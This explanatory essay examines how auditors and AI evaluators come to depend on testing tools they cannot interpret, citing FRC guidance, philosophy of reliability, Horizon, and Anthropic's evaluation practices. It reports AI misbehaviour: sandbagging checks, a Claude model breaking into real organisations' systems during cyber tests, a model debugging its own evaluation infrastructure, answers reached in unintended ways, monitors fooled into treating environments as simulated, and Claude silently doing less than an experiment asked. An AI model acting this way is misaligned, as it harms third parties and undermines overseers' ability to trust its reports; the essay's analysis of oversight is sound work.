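# Reliance of auditors and evaluators on AI testing tools they cannot interpret

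## What does it mean to rely on a testing tool you cannot interpret?

Auditors and evaluators have long used software for part of their work. People who test AI systems run programs that put questions to a system and mark its answers, and people who audit companies run programs that search the books for suspicious entries. Until recently, nearly all such programs followed rules written by a programmer, which anyone with the time and training could read. Many newer programs get their behaviour from training data, and often nobody, including their makers, can say how they reached a particular verdict. The person who signs the report is still responsible for it. Philosophers were asking whether someone in that position can have good grounds for belief well before anyone used a language model to grade a test.

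### The people and the tools

An *evaluator* tests an AI system or reports on the test results, and may work inside or outside the organisation that built it. An *auditor* checks accounts, records or a system for others and is responsible for the conclusion; a *financial auditor* does this for a company's accounts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the United Kingdom, has a team that inspects finished audits. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), the audits it inspects now involve more automated tools, and more kinds of them, than before. An inspector may therefore be checking the work of someone who relied on a tool.

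A *testing tool* is software that generates tests, runs them, grades the results or searches records for problems. Suppose an evaluator has to test an AI coding assistant, a system that writes software on request. Five sorts of tool might come into the job:

- A *test script* runs the assistant's code on 200 inputs and compares each output with the right answer.
- A *static analyser* reads the same code without running it and flags, say, a database command that includes text a stranger could have typed in.
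- An *AI judge* is a language model that grades or classifies the output of another system. Here it marks the assistant's explanation of its code for clarity, from one to five.
- An *automated auditing agent* is a language model with a brief and some freedom in how to carry it out. With instructions to find out whether the assistant hides failures, it makes up a project with a broken component, plays the customer for thirty messages and writes up the result.
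- A *transcript scanner* searches transcripts, the full records of what an AI system received, wrote and did during a test. It might go through ten thousand of them for cases where the assistant altered the tests to get a pass.

The test script and most static analysers are *deterministic instruments*, which follow fixed, written rules and give the same output for the same input. The AI judge and the auditing agent are *learned tools*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A transcript scanner can be either, depending on whether it searches for a list of phrases or uses a language model to read each transcript. A neural network that engineers have set up to always give the same output for the same input is still a learned tool, because its behaviour comes from training.

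Real products often mix the two. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an example of an imaginary audit firm that wants to find fraudulent journals, the individual entries in a company's books. Its older routines are deterministic, so a journal passes or fails a rule about, for instance, the hour it was posted. Its new detector scores journals by how unusual they are compared with the rest of the ledger. The firm keeps both because the detector may miss entries that a company regularly posts to the wrong account, since they are not unusual for that company. A written rule about suspicious pairs of accounts will still catch them.

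### Measuring the tool, and the person using it

In a hypothetical example, a tool of this kind checks 10,000 journals, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags 40 of the 50, so its *detection rate*, the share of real problems that it flags, is 80%. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 sound journals, a *false-alarm rate* of 2%. Although both rates look respectable, only 40 of the 239 flagged journals, about one in six, are fraudulent, and another ten frauds are among the 9,761 unflagged journals that nobody will review. The auditor discovers the false alarms by following them up, but nothing in the ordinary work reveals the ten misses. A user's own experience of a tool is therefore a one-sided record of its mistakes, which matters when people appeal to track records.

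People also make mistakes when using a tool. *Automation bias* means accepting a tool's wrong answer, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an auditor might approve a fraudulent journal entry because it was not flagged, though they would have questioned it without the tool. *Complacency* means checking a tool less than its known reliability warrants. It can go on for years without doing harm if the tool happens to be right. An auditor who rarely checks an excellent tool may not be complacent, but nobody can tell without knowing how reliable the tool is.

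*Deskilling* means losing, or never acquiring, the ability to do a task without the tool. It is measured by *unaided detection*, which is people's detection rate after the tool is taken away. Regulators have noticed the problem but have not yet done much about it. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) names the erosion of human expertise as a risk to audit firms, then sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits.

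### Three ways of not understanding a tool

A tool is *opaque* to a user who cannot follow the steps from input to output. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

In the mildest case, the user doesn't know how the tool works but someone else does. A financial auditor may have no idea why a bought-in static analyser flagged line 212, while the programmer who wrote the analyser could easily explain it. The auditor can ask the supplier, but suppliers do not always answer. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to get the full development history of an outside supplier's tool and may have to rely on independent assurance instead.

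Sometimes a tool's workings are not secret but involve more steps than anyone could follow, as is standard in computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two causes of opacity. A person may lack access to the steps because the machine produces and discards them too fast, or may have every step on paper but be unable to check them all in the time available. For example, someone who knows how a processor's circuits work can justify each step of a program that prints "hello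 world", but could not do so for a program whose steps would take several lifetimes to read.

For other tools, nobody can state the rule. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes this problem from computation that is too fast for people to follow, noting that opacity can also arise where no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs. Humphreys himself once conflated the two. In a passage of the book that *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reprints, he imagines slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step, and concludes that it would become transparent. That seems right for a weather simulation, where each step represents something, such as air moving from one region to the next, but wrong for an AI judge. An engineer could print out every multiplication behind a mark of two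 out of five and still be unable to say what the judge marks down. Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits this case better. Weinberg says that a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

A commercial AI judge is usually opaque in all of these ways. The supplier keeps the training data private, and the FRC notes that audit firms usually cannot obtain it. The computation is also far too long to follow, and no rule that anyone could state underlies it. More disclosure by the supplier would remove only the secrecy.

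### Knowing how and knowing why

Auditors have a related distinction. In the glossary to its review of automated tools, the FRC defines *interpretability* as the ability to understand how a tool and its algorithm reached an output, and *explainability* as the ability to understand and explain why. The FRC distinguishes the two more clearly in the guidance it issued alongside the review. Explainability concerns whether people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, which does not require understanding its inner mechanics. An explanation may be approximate, and it may be constructed afterwards from how inputs influence outputs.

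The FRC's imaginary audit shows how knowing the reason for a flag can help auditors. The detector flags a group of journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time of day. The auditors check the values and find them correct. Because they know the reason for the flag, they also check the unflagged journals with the same description, and discover that those have the wrong description, though the transactions are genuine. If the tool had returned only a score, the auditors might well have confirmed the values and stopped there. Nobody in the example needs to look inside the model. But the example is fictional, and the FRC wrote it so that the explanation is true. Whether explanations of real learned tools are true often enough to help is an empirical question.

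### Does anyone need to understand?

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it. This challenges the general principle behind the seemingly obvious idea that professionals should understand the grounds of their professional opinions. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though he had never seen the evidence. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none. Hardwig argued that if B has good reason to think A has made the inquiry needed to get the evidence, then B has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would grow less rational as their society learned more, which he considered absurd.

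Experts also rely on results they cannot explain themselves. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, from which the teams isolated 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced.

If physics works this way, an evaluator can hardly be at fault merely for using a tool that someone else understands. But Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals is sound only if it ends with a person who has the evidence. For the static analyser, that person is the programmer. For the AI judge, the evaluator can ask the supplier, and the supplier can ask its engineers, why this explanation got two out of five, but none of them has the reasons for that verdict. The engineers may have a measurement of how often the judge is right,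 but that is the sort of evidence B has about A, since it concerns the source rather than the claim. With a learned tool, everyone is in B's position, and only the tool itself could be in A's.

Humphreys accepts machines as epistemic authorities and writes that, in a growing number of sciences, authorities superior to human beings already exist. People must then work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. He also notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output, but he does not settle the dispute.

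Auditing raises a further problem that the physics example does not show. Hardwig's layman defers to the expert because the expert has examined the evidence. A shareholder who reads an audit opinion defers to the auditor for the same reason. But if the auditor has deferred to a tool, the shareholder is relying on that tool too, without realizing it.

### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Formanek give the best-known argument that an opaque computation can justify belief. They start from *reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, tomorrow's espresso is more likely to be good if today's good cup came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this view to simulations and call it *computational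 reliabilism*. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and the researcher doesn't need to examine its steps.

They do add a demand that Goldman did not make. A researcher who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons for saying so, and they name four places to find them:

1. verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematical model and against the world;
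2. robustness analysis, which asks whether quite different models agree;
3. the history of successful and failed implementations;
4. expert knowledge, which they think weak on its own.

Past success is thus only part of the case for relying on a tool, though it is usually what people mean when they say the tool "works".

Applying this argument to evaluators requires two cautions. First, "reliable" has more than one meaning. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that in measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results on repetition, and valid if its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. An AI judge that gives everything four out of five is perfectly reliable in this sense. Reliabilists mean something stronger, that the tool is mostly right. Second, Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, where verification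 means checking that a program faithfully represents an underlying mathematical model. An AI judge that grades explanations has no mathematical model of a good explanation to be verified against, so the case for relying on it has to rest on the other supports.

### The trouble with a track record

The main objection is that a track record covers only cases like those already seen. Durán and Formanek include this limitation in their own account, which says that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a *similar* one, and they warn that a method with a good history in one field can go wrong in another. The classic illustration is the first flight of Ariane 5, which Durán retells in his defence of reliabilism. The rocket's navigation software came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity grew too large for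 the 16-bit number in which the software tried to store it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

Evaluators are in a worse position than rocket engineers because much of their job is to find behaviour that nobody has seen before, in systems that did not exist last year. Auditors look for frauds designed not to resemble earlier ones. A tool's track record is therefore least likely to contain the cases that matter most, and, as the journal example showed, the tool's misses tend not to enter the record.

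Durán (2025) replies in *Beyond transparency*, which extends the theory from simulations to machine learning. He says reliability is a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases if they arose, and "not merely a matter of track record". Evidence for a propensity can come from outside the track record. Durán sorts the evidence into the algorithm's technical performance, its connection with established science, and its acceptance by the communities that debate and test it.

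Durán's best example is a classifier that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On some 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original classifier had evidently picked up something in the photographs. Durán argues that its output still gave nobody a reason to believe that a given person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the classifier was connected to those. It could have scored well by measuring something other than criminality.

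This reply is right about what reliability is, but it is less helpful on how anyone would know that a tool is reliable, because that depends heavily on what counts as the "appropriate range". Durán concedes that the real challenge is to identify the right indicators for a specific case, and that the chapter does not do this. He also grants that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some successes in the United States, though by some accounts these were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement.

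Humphreys later also objected that counting successes ignores how bad the failures are. If a face-matching program with an excellent record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, the error barely lowers its success rate, yet it may be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. Durán finds this objection compelling. He attributes such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators, and sets conditions under which users should suspend or revise their assessment of the algorithm. For a financial auditor, missing one enormous fraud because the tool failed to detect it would be this type of error.

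### What stands behind a thermometer

Nearly everyone relies on instruments they could not explain, and they are right to. Three things justify relying on a mercury thermometer, for example. First, there is a theory of how it works, which is that mercury expands when it warms, by more than the glass around it does and nearly in proportion to the temperature. Second, the maker can calibrate it against a standard by marking the tube in melting ice and again in boiling water at normal pressure. Third, its limits of use are known, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C and boils at about 357 °C. Durán similarly bases the microscope's reliability on the laws of optics, the observer's prior knowledge and a scientific community able to accept or reject an observation.

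The person reading the thermometer doesn't need to know any of this. Somebody else does, so Hardwig's condition holds. The theory doesn't have to be deep, either. Instrument makers sold good mercury thermometers for more than a century before physicists settled what heat is. They needed a regularity reliable enough that they could use it to predict where the instrument would stop working. For example, we can know that a mercury thermometer will fail at −50 °C without testing it there.

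Some learned tools have a modest theory of this sort. The journal detector flags whatever is rare in the ledger. From this, the imaginary firm could predict that the detector would miss a fraud committed regularly, and could add a written rule to catch it, without tracing any of the detector's calculations. The Ariane software was deterministic and had readable code, and Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found its limit.

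An AI judge does worse on each count. No one can sum up what it responds to in a sentence like "it flags what is rare." It is usually calibrated against human graders, who are not a fixed reference the way melting ice is for a thermometer. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a survey of twenty years of human grading of machine-written text that found no shared practice and often no definition of the quality being graded. They also looked at three papers that tested AI judges against one well-known set of human ratings for fluency. Only one gave the judge the definition the human raters had used, and the scales differed too. If another language model supplies the reference grades, there is also a risk of *shared errors*, mistakes that two checkers, or a checker and the system it checks, tend to make on the same cases.

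Without a theory of how a tool works, people have to discover the limits of its use by trial and then write them down. The FRC found that only two of the six largest audit firms in the United Kingdom explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in the forms they used to certify it. The others said they would communicate limitations, where relevant, through training and guidance.

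## How do evaluators come to depend on these tools?

Evaluators tend to come gradually to rely on a tool they cannot interpret, as each success makes the next task easier to hand over. The tool usually starts by drafting test material for a person to correct. Later it picks out what people should read, grades results, writes and repairs the tests, and finally reviews the report. Each handover has a sensible reason, generally too much material or too little time, but leaves the evaluator seeing less of the work. This order is a reconstruction, based mostly on AI companies' accounts of their own testing, and some teams use tools for all of these tasks at once.

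### Drafting

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few close accounts of how teams make these choices. In the summer of 2025, one of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a three-person university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team wanted recordings of real consultations between lecturers and the university's teaching experts, but recording might have discouraged lecturers from taking part. Staged conversations with four participants gave too little material. The developers then built a simulator that played a lecturer with a problem, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. That was still too few to train a model, so the team expanded the set to 1,000 with synthetic dialogues. The team had no time to evaluate the synthetic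 dialogues directly, so it looked only at what the chatbot wrote after training on them.

A person correcting a draft notices errors more easily than omissions. The developers had checked their simulator with an AI judge, which rated the dialogues good to excellent on criteria that included the breadth of the lecturers' concerns. But one expert could get through only two or three dialogues at a time before the problems began to repeat.

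A tool can also draft the measurement itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more work the new coding model did per turn. The model proposed several simple text patterns for counting things like clarifying questions and unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report with a conclusion. The patterns were deterministic, and the researcher could read every one. Judging whether they counted the right things is harder, especially once the report is finished.

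### Filtering

Evaluators start using AI to filter records when there are more than people can read. Before Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it checked whether the model had been *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the company's description of the method. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. A researcher then reviewed Sonnet 4.5's responses wherever it had given a nonzero score for sandbagging, or at least three out of ten for anything concerning. The researcher found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic conceded that this check could easily miss sandbagging that was subtle enough, and the researcher had no reason under this procedure to open a transcript that Sonnet 4.5 had scored at zero.

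The same arrangement can operate at a much larger scale. For eleven months, a misapplied setting switched off the filters that should have stopped Claude from helping with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

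So people read 92 transcripts and, as with the flagged journals, learn almost nothing about what the tool missed. Reading a sample of the unflagged exchanges would not help much. If staff read 300 at random and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% were harmful, which could still mean over a million harmful exchanges out of 133 million. Anyone looking for rare problems among that many exchanges has to use some kind of filter.

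### The incident that the search missed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the real internet. In these tests, the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in a few runs Claude attacked real organisations' systems. Each of those runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

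Anthropic described the search in an assessment it published that September. It had about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. One person spending five minutes on each would need more than six working years to read them, and five minutes is little time for a record of a 34-hour run. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which a language model decides where to look and what to open. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on July 30.

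In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

The first search apparently missed the fourth incident because the transcript was never included, not because a tool misjudged it. Nothing in the results showed that a transcript was missing. The three incidents the search found looked like a complete answer, and the gap became visible only when someone needed a list of the transcripts for another purpose.

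Anthropic then searched a much wider set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The set included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subsidiary agents. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

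The first stage is easier to check than the second. Someone who has its rules can work out what they would miss, such as a run that went online through a command that printed no address, but nobody can work out in the same way what the second stage would miss. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small number, and learned tools have misread this sort of material. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Claude's second-stage review did find that incident, but the claim that there were no others depends on Claude's reading, which would take a person over 400 years to repeat at five minutes per transcript.

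Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. Anthropic argues that its automated monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model, but the company didn't notice these runs until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

### Grading

The university team's experience shows how grading can pass to a tool even when everyone involved thinks people do it better. The developers first asked the teaching experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over because, after working with the experts, they thought they had a fair idea of how the experts would mark. They also used an AI judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the ratings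 experts and developers had given by hand.

They used the judge because the experts' time was expensive and the judge was always available, though none of them thought it was especially good. The technical lead called it "kind of a black box" when it gave no justification, and had found that adding something to its instructions could change the scores. The project manager said it was important to trust human involvement more.

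The experts still helped write the criteria, in three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. When they compared the judge's marks with their own, they found disagreements and tried to fix them by rewording the criteria. But they could not see how changing a criterion affected the marks, so their edits stayed small. The people best able to recognize a good answer therefore helped set the standard but saw few of the answers afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues studied a single university team, and the observer was a member of that team, so the account shows how this can happen but not how often.

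AI companies now use language models to grade whole conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes automated audits covering thousands of transcripts and follow-up investigations that ran autonomously. It also includes comparisons made with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, which produces transcripts that a second language model grades. An evaluator who works only from the scores doesn't see the conversations or the reasons the agent invented one situation rather than another.

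Outside evaluators must also work to the developer's deadline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz thinks that leaves time only for limited automated tests, though this is his inference, not the institute's account. Apollo Research, an independent safety laboratory, reached no formal assessment. Apollo would have needed more time to interpret the model's behaviour because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

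Companies impose similar deadlines on themselves. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs were hard to test in so short a period; a 34-hour run, for example, could not finish within it, whoever reviewed it.

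### Repairing the tests

A fault in the code that runs the tests can affect every result, whereas a wrong mark affects only one. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tests and fails 120, and the other 30 crash. Someone asks a coding assistant to stop the crashes, and it does so by skipping those 30 tests. The score rises from 70% to over 74%, although the model is no better. Because the assistant did what it was told and the program now runs without crashing, a person in a hurry has little reason to look further.

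Small errors of this sort do happen. In a revised version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after a better detection program caught cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. The best single-agent score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the card doesn't attribute the original oversight to AI-written code, but the correction shows that a published result depends on the software around the test.

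In a section of the original card headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company recognised that this could let a *misaligned* model, one with aims its developers did not intend, influence the system meant to measure it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

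Anthropic judged the risk with Opus 4.6 to be insignificant because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular because some of the evidence came through infrastructure that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair, but Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings, watched it in everyday use and brought in outside testers. The incident that surfaced in August raises a stronger objection. When the company wrote that it had found no evidence, an early version of this same model had already broken into real systems during a test, and nobody had noticed. The break-in shows how much the searches behind "no evidence" could miss at the time, though it does not prove that the model had dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic's preliminary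 view was that the break-in was no more severe than the other three incidents, which it attributed to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Both reasons also apply only to a model that intends harm, and not to the assistant that skips 30 tests by mistake, which seems the more likely problem for now.

Critics responded within days, though few of them thought Opus 4.6 itself was dangerous. Mowshowitz, in the first part of his review, wrote that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. He would probably have accepted the release after proper testing, but he no longer trusted the procedures to bring out the facts needed to stop a future model whose release would be a mistake. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, credited Anthropic for disclosing so much but said that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent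 evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, blamed competition between companies for loosening practices as the stakes rise. He also worried that punishing the most open company would teach the others to disclose less.

That last point is partly fair, because Anthropic was not the only company doing this. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its Codex team had used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training and to diagnose test results and evaluations. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) noted that some other software firms already used AI for similar work. Engineers who repair test software with an AI assistant are following ordinary practice, which may be why their teams pay so little attention to the change.

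Reliability, like deadlines, encourages dependence on these tools. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's observation, in its card for Mythos Preview, that people can usually give more capable models greater autonomy and still get good work from them, which creates "a natural incentive for users to oversee them less closely". *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reports that it was itself using the model widely, often with less frequent human interaction than earlier models had received.

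When people check an AI's work less often, they learn of problems later. Mowshowitz recounts a case from the August 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic asked Claude, as part of a controlled safety experiment, to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Staff discovered these partial refusals three days later, when someone went through the notebooks by hand. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the refusal, given the request, but he agrees that silently doing less than the task required could become dangerous.

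### Reviewing the report

The final job is to check whether the written report gives a fair account of what the organisation knows. People have mostly done this, and their reviews of Anthropic's reports have sometimes been severe. An internal team and METR both reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025. Anthropic published a broader Risk Report in February 2026, and METR (2026) concluded that its section on AI systems that automate research and development did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk was very low. METR had seen non-public material, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further evidence from an earlier review, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

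The next Risk Report appeared on August 14. It was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and included a 24-minute review by an instance of Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew.

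Mythos 5 began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
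- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about model alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the official level of misalignment risk, which the report moved from very low to low.

The review was substantive, and language models are well suited to searching a company's messages and code for omissions. Readers can find some support for the second criticism in the report, which describes a filter that had failed for several generations of models without anyone noticing. They cannot check the third because the incident is still secret. Outsiders also cannot tell what else a thorough reviewer would have found, since there is no known detection rate for omissions in a risk report. METR's questions at least provide a record of what a person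 thought to ask.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of these reports, but it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic called Mythos 5's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It published the report without doing so.

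## How do learned tools fail differently from deterministic instruments?

Anthropic's first search for incidents failed for a reason unrelated to how a language model processes text. Ordinary software also fails, and its faults can persist for years. In two of the clearest recent cases of misplaced trust in a computer system, the fault was in code that a programmer could have read.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

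Fujitsu supplied the UK Post Office with Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the subpostmasters who ran the branches, most of them self-employed, to cover it. Many of the shortfalls existed only in the software. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There were only 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. Parliament quashed the later convictions by statute in May 2024.

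Horizon's Dalmellington bug was a typical deterministic failure. If the screen seemed to freeze while a clerk was recording a delivery of cash, and the clerk pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded the delivery again. The books then showed money that the branch had never received. A programmer with access to the system could repeat the keystrokes, find the instruction responsible and work out which branches it had affected.

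A subpostmaster on trial had no such access. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer evidence out of court unless it met certain technical requirements, and a prosecution could fail if it did not. Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section. Courts then relied on a common law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to show this is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A defendant might have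 to raise a doubt about the computer before anyone would hand over the error logs needed to do so.

DIGIT reports the government's view that the wrongful convictions came instead from deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but a party can hide a fault more easily when the court assumes there isn't one.

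The problem also predated Horizon. The earlier system, Capture, ran from floppy disks on separate machines. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that its program was wrong too. When he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. By the time of the debate, the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

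Peers were debating an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would have abolished the presumption. Under it, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited a comparison from the minister, which said that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone relies on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal justice still functioned in these countries. The government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot noted that this left the presumption in place, which he called an absurdity.

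The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved narrower amendments, on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, appears not to change the rules on hearsay or computer evidence. The presumption was therefore still in place in the middle of 2026.

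The committee's worry is reasonable. *Computer-Generated Evidence*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls for revising the presumption but also warns that proving the accuracy of all computer evidence would waste scarce court time. Someone has to decide which computers to presume accurate, and knowing how different kinds of tool fail helps with that decision.

### A flag that switched off the filters

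Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors for eleven months, also because of a written instruction. The filters are *classifiers*, tools that sort exchanges into harmful and harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones, but ordinary software determines whether they run. The Next Web reports that a flag, an on/off setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use, turned off both blocking and logging on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. As a result, none of the roughly 133 million exchanges reached any review mechanism.

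The missing logs help explain why this lasted so long. If only the blocking had been off, someone reading the logs might have noticed harmful requests being answered. With both off, the platforms raised no alarms, just as safe platforms would have raised none. In its February 2026 Risk Report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered these platforms a possible source of risk. The company has since revised that report's verdict. rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a quiet, retroactive change in the rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, from very low risk to low. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

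This failure was total and uniform, since all traffic with the flag lost both protections. A single forbidden question sent through a contractor's account would have exposed the problem on the first day, and once Anthropic found the flag, it could identify which traffic had gone unprotected. If the classifier had instead become slightly worse at recognising dangerous biology, one test question would not have been enough to reveal the decline, because the classifier might have blocked that question and let another through. Nobody could have listed the affected exchanges either.

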